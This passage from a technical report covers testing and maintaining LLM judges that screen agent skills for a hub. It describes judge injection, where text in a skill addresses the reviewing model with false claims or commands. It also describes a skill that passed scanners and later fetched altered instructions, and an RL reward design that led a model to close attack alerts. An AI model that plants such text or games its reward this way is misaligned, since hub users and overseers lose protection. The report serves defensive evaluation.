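p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), summed over i = 0 to c,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The result depends on how far the two groups of lost skills overlap. With no overlap, b is 19, c is 4 and p is about 0.003. If all four skills lost with neutral text were also among the 19, b is 15, c is 0 and p is about 0.00006. Chance is an unlikely explanation either way. With no overlap, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is about 3 to 13 points.

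The results should also include the ten skills that the judge missed in plain form. A plea to reviewers is suspicious in itself, so the added text may lead the judge to flag a skill it had passed. If the judge now flags five of the ten but misses 19 skills it had caught, overall recall falls from 95% to 88%. The evaluator should report the 19 losses and the five gains as well as the net change.

In three identical runs by Yang and colleagues, skill-vetter changed its verdict on 33% of the skills in one dataset, and skill-scanner did so on 16%. With a judge this variable, it is better to run it several times on each version of the component and compare how often it flags each one.

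The test should include commands, false claims, and text meant to provoke a refusal, because a judge may ignore commands but still believe false claims. If the evaluator writes all of these texts in advance, the result covers only those texts. Testing against an attacker who can revise the text after each verdict requires the kind of adaptive test described earlier.

An agent reads everything in SKILL.md, so text added to influence the judge can also change what the agent does, unlike comments in a program, which have no effect when it runs. The evaluator should therefore have an agent run the altered skill to check that it still does harm. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) makes a related distinction between a judge that has been misled and one that is responding to a real change in the content. If the added text makes the agent ask before it uploads a file, a milder verdict may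 be correct.

The same study found that a judge's resistance to attack varied greatly with the wording of its prompt, so a result from the paired test applies only to the prompt used in that test.

### Benign components that quote injections

A judge could do very well on the paired test by flagging every component that contains typical injection phrases. It would then block training material on prompt injection, guides to writing safer prompts, and security scanners that ship with test cases. The benign part of the test needs plenty of such components.

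Existing detectors sometimes mistake harmless text for an attack on the agent. Yang and colleagues traced some false findings to text that resembled such an attack. In 40% of these, a keyword or pattern had matched unrelated text, and in another 45%, the instructions served the skill's real task.

Testers can also pair benign components by replacing the quoted phrases with neutral text. In a hypothetical example, if a judge flags 30 of 100 benign components with the quotations and 5 of the same 100 without them, the quotations add 25 percentage points to its false positive rate on this kind of component.

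Some cases are hard to label. VirusTotal found installable skills whose hidden instructions only opened a calculator or contained a placeholder where the harmful command would go. A researcher may have written them as demonstrations, but an agent that installed one might still follow the instructions. They don't belong in the benign set, and an evaluator can report them separately.

### Whether the model can overrule the rules

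Many detectors combine fixed rules, which persuasive text cannot change, with a language model, which catches far more. How much a misled model can damage the result depends on how the detector combines the two.

In skill-scanner, the model can add findings or raise their severity but can't remove anything the rules found. In skillspector, the model reviews all the findings and keeps only those it confirms with enough confidence. The first four rows below come from the tests by Yang and colleagues, and the last follows from the designs.

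| | skill-scanner | skillspector |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, rules alone | 12.0% | 17.3% |
| False positive rate, rules and LLM | 16.6% to 17.8% | 7.0%, 10.3% or 22.2%, depending on the backend |
| Recall, rules alone | 36.1% | 52.0% |
| Recall, rules and LLM | 88.1% to 95.1% | 68.7% to 94.2% |
| Recall if added text misled the LLM every time | 36.1% | 0% |

A model that can discard findings is very useful to a hub. Per 10,000 benign skills, skillspector's model removes about 1,030 false alarms with the Qwen3.6 backend, while skill-scanner's adds between 460 and 580. (With GPT-5.4, skillspector's model adds more false alarms than it removes.)

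The same power lets the model clear real threats, even when there is no sign of an attacker addressing it. Yang and colleagues counted 109 cases across three backends in which the model's review let through a malicious skill that skillspector's rules alone would have blocked. The rules caught 461 malicious skills, which makes 1,383 correct detections across the three backends, and the model overturned about 8% of them. Most of these misses occurred with Qwen3.6, which also removed the most false alarms.

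If the model can only add findings, judge injection can't push recall below that of the rules. This offers little protection when the rules miss most attacks. On the OASB dataset, whose attacks are written in plain language, skill-scanner's rules caught only 7.5% of the malicious skills. An attacker who writes such a skill usually needs only to mislead the model.

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* describes a system in which the model gives the verdict unless a fixed calculation rates the skill's risk as high or critical. The skill then counts as malicious even if the model calls it safe. In one case, the model passed a skill with a concealed remote command line, and this override caught it. On real-world skills, the system's F1 was 0.68, against 0.47 for the same model working alone. We can't attribute all of that improvement to the override, because the model also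 received a structured summary of the skill's behaviour that it lacked when working alone.

Letting rules override the model is practical only for rules that rarely flag benign skills. If a hub made all of skill-scanner's blocking rules final, it would block 12% of benign skills. The findings of ClawHub's rule engine, which raised no false alarms in the same tests, could safely be final, though they catch few malicious skills. For rules between these extremes, a hub can let the model dispute findings and have a person review the disagreements.

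Rules can also help by giving the model something to check. When Thornton gave code reviewers hints from conventional analysis tools, they detected 96.9% of the flaws, including 47% of those they had missed before. These results are probably too optimistic for skills, because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that such tools could detect every flaw in his benchmark, and many attacks in skills trigger no rule.

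### Marking the component as data

The usual protection is to put the component between tags and tell the model that everything inside them is untrusted. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) uses such a prompt and also asks the model to look for attempts to manipulate other models. *SkillScreen* does much the same. Because tags are only text, they work only if the model treats what is inside them as untrusted, and the surrounding software has to stop a component from including fake tags.

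Warning a judge about false claims helps, but not enough. In a different paper also called *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that direct commands changed none of one model's 35 correct verdicts on malware, while false claims changed 30. In a repeat test, a prompt telling the model to verify such claims cut the benign verdicts from 29 to 15.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* found that attacks on the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, were considerably more effective than attacks through user content. A hub should therefore keep every part of a component, including its name and description, out of the judge's system prompt.

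Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads the code. When Thornton tried this, weaker models detected fewer flaws because they lost helpful context. Removing comments from skills could be worse, because in 28 of VirusTotal's malicious skills, the harmful instruction was in a comment that agents read but web pages don't display. A judge that never saw the comment would miss the attack, so it is safer to make hidden text visible to the judge than to delete it.

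Another approach is to search for injected text before the judge runs. Detectors often miss this text or flag too much else, even though, as Fetterman points out, it has to be readable and is therefore always detectable. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tested five injection detectors on coding agents' instruction files, and none was reliable at a usable false positive rate. Those injections targeted agents. False claims aimed at a judge may be even harder to detect, because filters mostly look for the wording of commands.

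### Limiting what the judge can say and do

A judge that may answer only "safe" or "malicious" can't pass an attacker's text on to the next program, and software can reject any other answer. But the judge can still be wrong, and a fixed format doesn't guarantee consistent answers, even without an attacker. *SkillScreen* asked Grok 4.3 for a yes-or-no verdict and a probability, and the two contradicted each other on 242 of 1,947 skills in one dataset and 253 of 1,384 in another.

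One-word answers also omit the explanation that might reveal that the judge was misled. A better format lists each finding with the file and line it refers to, so that ordinary software can check it against the component.

Another way to limit the damage is to take away the judge's tools, as Yang and colleagues did for skill-vetter. If the judge can run commands or open web pages, a component that persuades it may give the attacker access to the hub's own systems. Without those tools, the worst result is a wrong verdict. This protection comes from the design and doesn't make the verdict more accurate. The judge also can't examine scripts that a skill downloads later unless a separate program fetches and saves them first.

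### Adding a second judge

Text that misleads one judge may also mislead a second, because both read the same text. If their failures were independent, text that misled each judge 10% of the time would mislead both only 1% of the time. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that text JudgeDeceiver had tuned against a small open model succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. These results are far from what independence would predict, though they come from old models that were grading answers rather than judging security.

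Different models sometimes react differently. In Cloudflare's test, very large numbers of notices raised one model's detection rate to 91%, while another model's rate stayed below normal however many there were. A second judge is more likely to help if it uses a different backend and prompt and reads the component directly. If it reads only the first judge's explanation, it may pick up the attacker's claims from it.

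A second judge also adds false alarms. If either judge can block a skill and each has a false positive rate of 6%, the combined rate is between 6% and 12%. The paired test should therefore evaluate both judges together and include the benign components that quote injections.

### Refusing to pass what nobody has read

A judge can fail without giving a wrong answer. In Cloudflare's test, some of the strongest models returned garbled text or refusals when a script contained 1,000 or more notices. Instructions that exceed a size limit, as some did with skill-scanner, may never reach the model. If the hub publishes the component after either failure, the attacker gains as much as from a "safe" verdict.

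Software often continues by default when a scan fails. VirusTotal (2026) describes a plugin that lets an agent continue if the service is unreachable. That may be reasonable for someone in the middle of a task, but a hub can usually wait before deciding whether to publish a new skill.

Treating every incomplete scan as malicious can cause false alarms. One of skill-scanner's rules does this by rating incomplete analysis as a high-severity problem, and Yang and colleagues attribute 6% of the findings behind their detectors' false alarms to content that a detector could not fully examine. A third outcome, "not reviewed", avoids labelling the component either safe or malicious. The hub holds it back until a scan succeeds or a person has read it. An attacker could still fill the review queue with unreadable uploads, so the hub would need to limit how many each account can submit.

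The paired test should count these failures separately. Suppose another 12 of the 190 skills in the earlier example get no verdict when they contain text addressed to the judge. An evaluator who drops failed scans, as Cloudflare did with malformed answers, would report 19 losses out of 178, or 10.7%. If the hub publishes skills that get no verdict, the real loss is 31 out of 190, or 16.3%. If it holds them back, the loss stays at 10%.

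## Re-testing and updating a judge in use

A test score describes one combination of backend model, prompt, rules and threshold, measured on components from one period. A hub that keeps using a judge will change most of that combination within months, and authors will keep changing what they upload.

### Four events that void a score

| Event | What it voids | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| A new backend model | Recall, false positive rate and resistance to judge injection | The full test, with wild and generated skills scored separately |
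| An edited prompt, rule set or threshold | The same, plus any test set whose results the editor saw | The full test, on skills newer than the edit |
| A new attack campaign | The claim that the test set covers current attacks | The unchanged judge, on skills from the campaign |
| A changed component | The verdict on that component | The judge, on the new version |

Changing the backend model can make a judge much worse, even if the judge's code stays the same. Yang and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard with three backends on MalWild, their name for the 157 wild skills from Liu and colleagues. Its F1 was 0.79 with Qwen3.6, 0.59 with GPT-5.4 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4, which caught only 9 of the 95 confirmed malicious skills. Pooled across all seven datasets, F1 for the same three versions was between 0.86 and 0.90, so a team that checked only the pooled score would have seen little wrong with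 a switch to DeepSeek-V4.

Variation between runs can't explain the gap. Over three runs with Qwen3.6, the F1 on MalWild averaged 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.06. But the team had switched off Qwen3.6's reasoning, a change in settings, because it made a single audit take more than 1,000 seconds. The reasoning setting should be recorded as part of a judge's version.

A hub also cannot predict a backend's effect on one detector from its effect on another. The table gives recall on the same 95 malicious skills.

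| Detector | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner, rules and LLM | 92% | 93% | 39% |
| skillspector, rules and LLM | 48% | 78% | 99% |
| skill-vetter | 87% | 91% | 66% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 73% | 9% | 47% |

GPT-5.4 was the best backend for skillspector and the worst for skill-scanner and skill-vetter. One campaign may explain much of this, because a single template produced 85 of the original 157 skills. At least 23 of these 95 skills must come from that template, and most of them could. A backend that misjudges the template misses all the skills made from it. The results may therefore exaggerate how much backends differ on unrelated attacks, but the full difference would matter to a hub facing that campaign.

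Hubs don't always choose when to switch a judge to a new model. Saul and colleagues lost access to Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the middle of an experiment and had to finish it with Gemini 3.1. A hub whose judge runs on a provider's model should test the likely successor before the provider withdraws the current one.

Re-testing costs much less than judging a whole hub again. At the prices Yang and colleagues report, running skill-vetter on their 1,477 test skills costs about $2 with Qwen3.6 and $750 with GPT-5.4. Running it on a hub of 85,000 skills costs about $100 with Qwen3.6 and $43,000 with GPT-5.4.

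An old test set can still show that an update has made a judge worse, if the new version misses attacks that the old one reliably caught. A good score on the old set is much weaker evidence that the new version works well, because the new backend's training data may have included those skills.

A new attack campaign doesn't change the judge, but it may reveal a gap in the test. The hub should run the current judge on the campaign's skills before anyone edits the prompt, because testing on them afterwards can only show whether the edit worked on the examples it was based on.

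### Tying a verdict to a fixed version

A component's behavior can change even when its files don't. In June 2026, the security firm AIR published a harmless demonstration skill, presented as a tool for building web pages. The Hacker News (2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA. The skill sent agents to setup instructions on an outside page that AIR controlled, and AIR changed the page after the review. The new instructions had agents run a script that only collected the user's email address.

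AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody has confirmed that figure. AIR was launching a skill marketplace and had a commercial reason to make the problem look large. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the number to AIR. Other parts of the story have better support, since *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's file, submission and review on GitHub.

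The scanners checked only the submitted files, and running them again on those files would probably have given the same verdicts. Re-testing the judge would not have exposed the change either. The mistake was assuming that an approval of the files also covered the page they pointed to.

A hub can tie each verdict to a hash, a short fingerprint of the component's files that changes if any byte in them changes. The record should also name the judge's exact version and the date, and a component whose hash has changed should need a new verdict. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a hash check at Workloft, a small firm that uses agents. The check covers 60 skills, plugins and local tool-server packages, takes about six seconds a day and handled all ten planted test cases correctly. When a component changes, Workloft waits 14 days before trusting it again,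 unless someone overrides the wait with a written reason.

Workloft's check would have missed AIR's change because the page was never in the skill's folder. To cover such cases, a hub has to save the outside content, include it in the review and the hash, and have agents use the saved copy. If that is impossible, the hub can refuse skills that take instructions from pages their authors can edit. Checking the page daily is weaker because the page can change between checks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of skills rely on such content, which would be about 2,000 on a hub of 67,000, so the extra work is limited.

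### What to monitor while labels are late

A hub's operators learn about false alarms quickly, because skill authors appeal and reviewers read the flags. They learn about missed attacks only when somebody reports harm or a researcher finds the malicious skill, which can take months.

The delay in discovering misses makes recent performance look too good. Suppose 50 malicious skills arrive every month and the judge always catches 40, a recall of 80%. If outsiders have exposed two of the ten misses after one month, recall appears to be 40 out of 42, or 95%. If they have exposed eight after six months, it appears to be 83%. A chart of monthly recall drawn on any given day would show a recent improvement even though true recall had stayed the same. Measuring each month's skills at the same age, such as 90 days after upload, removes most of this bias.

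Some problems can be detected without labels. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) used BODMAS, a collection of timestamped Windows programs, to track a malware classifier over 14 months. He trained it with LightGBM on the first three months and set its threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. He then tested it on each of the other eleven months, alongside a version retrained every month. The table shows the results for six of those months.

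| Month | ROC-AUC, trained once | Recall, trained once | False positive rate, trained once | Recall, retrained monthly | False positive rate, retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.9993 | 97.8% | 0.05% | 97.8% | 0.05% |
| January 2020 | 0.9995 | 98.5% | 0.35% | 99.1% | 0.34% |
| February 2020 | 0.9986 | 98.6% | 0.62% | 95.9% | 0.03% |
| May 2020 | 0.9998 | 97.6% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 0.08% |
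| July 2020 | 0.9995 | 96.2% | 0.06% | 99.5% | 0.19% |
| September 2020 | 0.9997 | 96.2% | 0.10% | 99.5% | 0.12% |

ROC-AUC never fell below 0.9986, yet in February the threshold produced six times the intended rate of false positives. ROC-AUC barely changes when this happens, because a benign file just above the threshold still scores lower than 98.6% of the malware. If an extra 0.52% of benign files move to that position, ROC-AUC falls by at most 0.0052 × 0.014, or about 0.00007, which is too small to notice on a chart.

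The hub's reviewers would notice the false positives. With a prevalence of 0.16% and a recall of 98.6%, a rise in the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.62% cuts precision from 61% to 20% and increases the number of flags per 100,000 files from about 260 to 780. Canale therefore recommends monitoring both ROC-AUC and how often scores cross the alert threshold, which can be measured without labels.

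Retraining helped, but not every month. In January, the retrained version raised almost as many false alarms as the original, perhaps because its training data did not yet include whatever changed that month. In February, it nearly eliminated false alarms but caught 2.7 percentage points less malware. Its advantage was clearest later, as new families grew from 1.3% of the malware in November to 18% in July. The original classifier, trained only once, caught 70% to 96% of the new families, compared with 97% to 99% of the known ones.

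These results come from a conventional classifier, and a judge may give only a verdict with no score. Operators can still track its flag rate, preferably separately for each kind of component, because an average can hide a sharp change in one kind. Canale also tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. MalConv flagged 0.09% of benign programs built with familiar software tools and 29.9% of those built with a set of tools absent from its training. If 1% of a hub's uploads began to come from a new source like this, the overall flag rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points, but nearly a third of those honest authors would get a warning.

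A higher flag rate can also mean that more malware is arriving. Reading 50 randomly chosen flags usually settles which it is.

The flag rate is a poor indicator of missed attacks. The skill-vetter version with a false positive rate of 6.3% would flag about 6,440 of 100,000 skills if 0.16% of them were malicious. If its recall fell from 93% to 70%, it would raise 37 fewer flags, but the total typically varies by about 80 through chance alone.

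Planted malicious skills give a quicker warning, because the tester knows their labels from the start. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports that skillspector, running only its rules, blocked nine of ten planted skills. The 95% confidence interval for that block rate is about 60% to 98%, so a test this small can reveal a broken judge but not a ten-point decline. Such a test also covers only attacks the tester thought of.

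A hub that measures only false alarms can count an update as a success even when it causes more attacks to be missed. In a simulated company network, Canale had a small Gemini model review the alerts from an earlier detection stage and close those it considered harmless. False alarms fell from 32.7 to 2.7 a day, but 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stage had detected were left with no alert.

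### Auditing the components that passed

To estimate how many attacks a judge misses, reviewers have to examine components it passed. If they check n randomly chosen ones and find none malicious, the 95% upper confidence limit on the malicious share of passed components is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 300 components, the limit is about 1%.

That limit is almost useless when malicious skills are rare. Suppose the same judge, with a recall of 93%, screens 100,000 skills, 0.16% of them malicious. It passes about 93,560 skills, of which 11 are malicious. If a sample of 300 passed skills contains no malicious ones, the limit still allows up to 930 misses among all the passed skills, so recall could be as low as 14%.

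The sample can't distinguish a good judge from a useless one. If the judge had missed all 160 malicious skills, 300 randomly chosen passes would still contain none of them about 60% of the time. At the 1.9% prevalence that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured, the judge with 93% recall would miss about 130 skills, and a sample of 300 would still contain none of them about 65% of the time. To bring the limit down to the true share in the first example, reviewers would have to read about 25,000 skills, which would take more than 6,000 hours at 15 minutes each.

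The hub therefore needs to look where misses are more likely. It can check skills that the judge passed after reporting a problem, since these accounted for most of the misses by language-model detectors in the tests by Yang and colleagues. It can also check skills that another detector flagged.

Reviewers then examine a larger share of the suspicious groups, and the hub weights each group's result by the group's size. If group h contains N_h passed skills and reviewers find m_h malicious ones among n_h examined, the estimated number of misses is

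M = Σ N_h × m_h / n_h, summed over the groups.

The results below are invented, for a hub whose judge caught 150 malicious skills and passed 90,000 skills.

| Group of passed skills | Size | Examined | Malicious | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge reported a problem but passed the skill | 2,000 | 500 | 10 | 40 |
| Only another detector flagged the skill | 10,000 | 300 | 1 | 33 |
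| All others | 78,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 90,000 | 1,100 | 11 | 73 |

The estimated recall is 150 out of 223, or 67%. Without weights, the hub would apply the sample's 1% malicious rate (11 of 1,100 skills) to all 90,000 and conclude that the judge had missed 900. It would then estimate recall at 14%, only because the reviewers had deliberately sampled more heavily where malicious skills were most likely.

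The weighted estimate is rough. The single malicious skill found in the second group represents an estimated 33, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 190. Finding none in the last group is compatible with up to 780 misses. Targeted sampling finds many more misses for the same effort, but it can't rule out attacks that neither the judge nor any other detector rates as suspicious. The hub can reduce that uncertainty by splitting the last group, for example by creating a separate group for skills that come from new accounts or depend on outside pages.

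The weights are valid only if reviewers choose skills at random within each group and every passed skill belongs to some group. Reviewers should not see which group a skill came from, because they might look harder at skills from the suspicious groups.

### Comparing ways to update

Saul and colleagues compared several ways of keeping a detector accurate, also on BODMAS. The figures are averages over the twelve months after training.

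| Method | New labels needed | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained once | None | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Classifier retrained monthly | 1% of the previous month's files | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Rules written by an LLM | None | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| The same rules, with an LLM deciding unclear cases | None | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident: classifier, rules and LLM vote | None | 96.4% | 0.03% |

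**Retraining with selective labelling.** Labelling every new file is expensive, so maintainers often label only some of them. Saul and colleagues labelled a random 1%, about 66 files a month, and retraining on these recovered much of the lost recall. They cite earlier work on BODMAS in which more elaborate selection did no better than random choice.

That result would not carry over to a hub. More than half of the files in their experiment were malware, so 66 random files included nearly 40 malicious ones. At a prevalence of 0.16%, a random sample of 66 skills would include a malicious one about once every nine months. A hub has to deliberately choose which skills to label, and the targeted audit can supply them. Retraining also does little against deliberate evasion, as McFadden and colleagues found with Android malware.

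Developers can retrain a language model too, but a poorly chosen reward can make it worse. Canale fine-tuned a small model to review security alerts and tested it on attack types absent from its training. After one pass through labelled examples, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about those attacks. A second pass reduced the rate to 13%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions, raised the rate from 36% to between 43% and 86% in six runs.

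The reward may explain why. Closing an alert earned +1 if it was a false alarm and −1 if it was an attack, while sending it to a person earned 0 for a false alarm and +0.5 for an attack. If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, the expected reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it to a person, so closing has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.4. Training on this reward can therefore favor closing an alert that the model considers 39% likely to be an attack. Canale calls this explanation a hypothesis, and a heavier penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

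**LLM-written rules.** Trident used Gemini to write 13,998 rules from one month of malware. It discarded rules that matched any of 7,006 benign files or failed other checks, leaving 8,648. One discarded rule flagged programs that change the computer's proxy settings, which 2.3% of the benign files did.

The surviving rules still had an average false positive rate of 1.6% in later months. A rule that matches none of the 7,006 benign files can still have an actual false positive rate of up to 0.04%, and these small rates add up over thousands of rules. A hub that generates many rules therefore needs to test them together on fresh benign components.

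The classifier's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year, while Trident's stayed at about 0.975 without any new labels. Part of that advantage may come from Gemini's training data, which extends years past the malware in the test. Trident is still attractive for hubs because it checks rules mainly against benign examples, and hubs have plenty of those. But Saul and colleagues did not test it on skills, and its rules depend on a record of what a program did in a sandbox. Programs that hid their behaviour or crashed in the sandbox left little for the rules to match. An attack that only slants an agent's answers might not leave a useful record either.

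**Abstaining on unfamiliar items.** A detector can also leave some items undecided. Trident's rules give no verdict when a file matches between one and six groups of similar rules. When an LLM classified those files, the rules' false positive rate fell from 1.6% to 0.24%, and recall fell by 0.6 points. A hub could send such files to a person instead.

Abstaining works only if the detector can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, and a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to them. Canale's fine-tuned models reported a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because their training examples all used that number. Two commercial models had Brier scores (the average squared error of their stated probabilities) of 0.25 and 0.18, while a model that always answered 50% would score 0.25. The number of matching rules, or disagreement between detectors, is a more promising signal. An evaluator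 should report how many items the judge declined and count a declined attack as caught only if the reviewer then catches it.

### What the prompt-revision test establishes

Editing the prompt is the quickest way to update a judge. After analysing skill-vetter's failures, Yang and colleagues added two blocks of text to its prompt. One tells the judge that once it has identified an attack, it should not dismiss it for reasons such as the absence of code. The other describes ordinary behaviour that the judge should not treat as malicious.

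They tested both versions on 150 malicious and 150 benign previously unsampled skills from each of two benchmarks used in the failure analysis, MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench. They also used 154 malicious and 112 benign skills from SkillSafetyBench, which was not used in that analysis. The table gives averages over three runs, before and after the revision.

| Test set | Backend | Missed attacks | False alarms | F1 |
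|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | Qwen3.6 | 22.7 → 19.7 | 12.7 → 7.7 | 0.878 → 0.905 |
| MalSkillBench | GPT-5.4 | 10.7 → 6.3 | 66.3 → 8.7 | 0.784 → 0.950 |
| MalSkillBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 19.3 → 5.0 | 0.867 → 0.933 |
| SkillTrustBench | Qwen3.6 | 8.7 → 7.3 | 5.7 → 2.7 | 0.952 → 0.966 |
| SkillTrustBench | GPT-5.4 | 1.3 → 2.0 | 53.0 → 15.0 | 0.846 → 0.946 |
| SkillTrustBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.7 → 6.3 | 5.7 → 2.3 | 0.962 → 0.971 |
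| SkillSafetyBench | Qwen3.6 | 109.3 → 114.3 | 1.7 → 0.7 | 0.445 → 0.402 |
| SkillSafetyBench | GPT-5.4 | 52.3 → 32.3 | 7.7 → 1.7 | 0.772 → 0.877 |
| SkillSafetyBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 103.0 → 65.3 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.496 → 0.723 |

F1 rose in eight of the nine settings, by up to 22.7 points. The test is good evidence that the new text also helps on skills the team had not studied. The fall in false alarms is the most consistent result and the most valuable to a hub. If 1% of skills were malicious, GPT-5.4's new rates on MalSkillBench would raise its precision from about 2% to 14%.

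The largest gain, with DeepSeek-V4 on SkillSafetyBench, is also the least certain, because the number of missed attacks after the revision had a standard deviation of 22 between runs. The improvement is probably real, but three runs are too few to estimate its size precisely.

Two of the three test sets come from benchmarks that the team had already analysed. The new skills in those sets may repeat familiar attack patterns, so they are a weak test of unfamiliar ones. SkillSafetyBench is a better test. The same text helped two backends on it and slightly hurt the third. Even after the revision, recall on SkillSafetyBench was 26% with Qwen3.6, 58% with DeepSeek-V4 and 79% with GPT-5.4.

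The revision also changed the best backend on MalSkillBench from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4. So a hub can't assume that a prompt and a backend chosen in separate tests will work well together.

The experiment did not measure drift. Yang and colleagues corrected weaknesses that skill-vetter already had, and did not require the test skills to be newer than the revision. They also left out the two wild datasets, where changing the backend had caused the largest drops, and did not test against an attacker who had read the revised text. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long the 22.7-point improvement will last.

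A hub can test whether a new version of its judge has higher recall by running it alongside the old version on incoming skills, while acting only on the old version's verdicts. Skills that get the same verdict from both versions can't affect the difference in recall, so reviewers need to read only the disagreements. Suppose the two versions disagree on 400 of 30,000 uploads, and reviewers find that those 400 include six malicious skills that only the new version flagged and one that only the old version flagged. The hub then knows that the new version caught five more attacks, even though it doesn't know how many both versions missed. But McNemar's test gives p = 0.125 for this six-to-one split, so the hub should run both versions for longer before concluding that the new one has higher recall.
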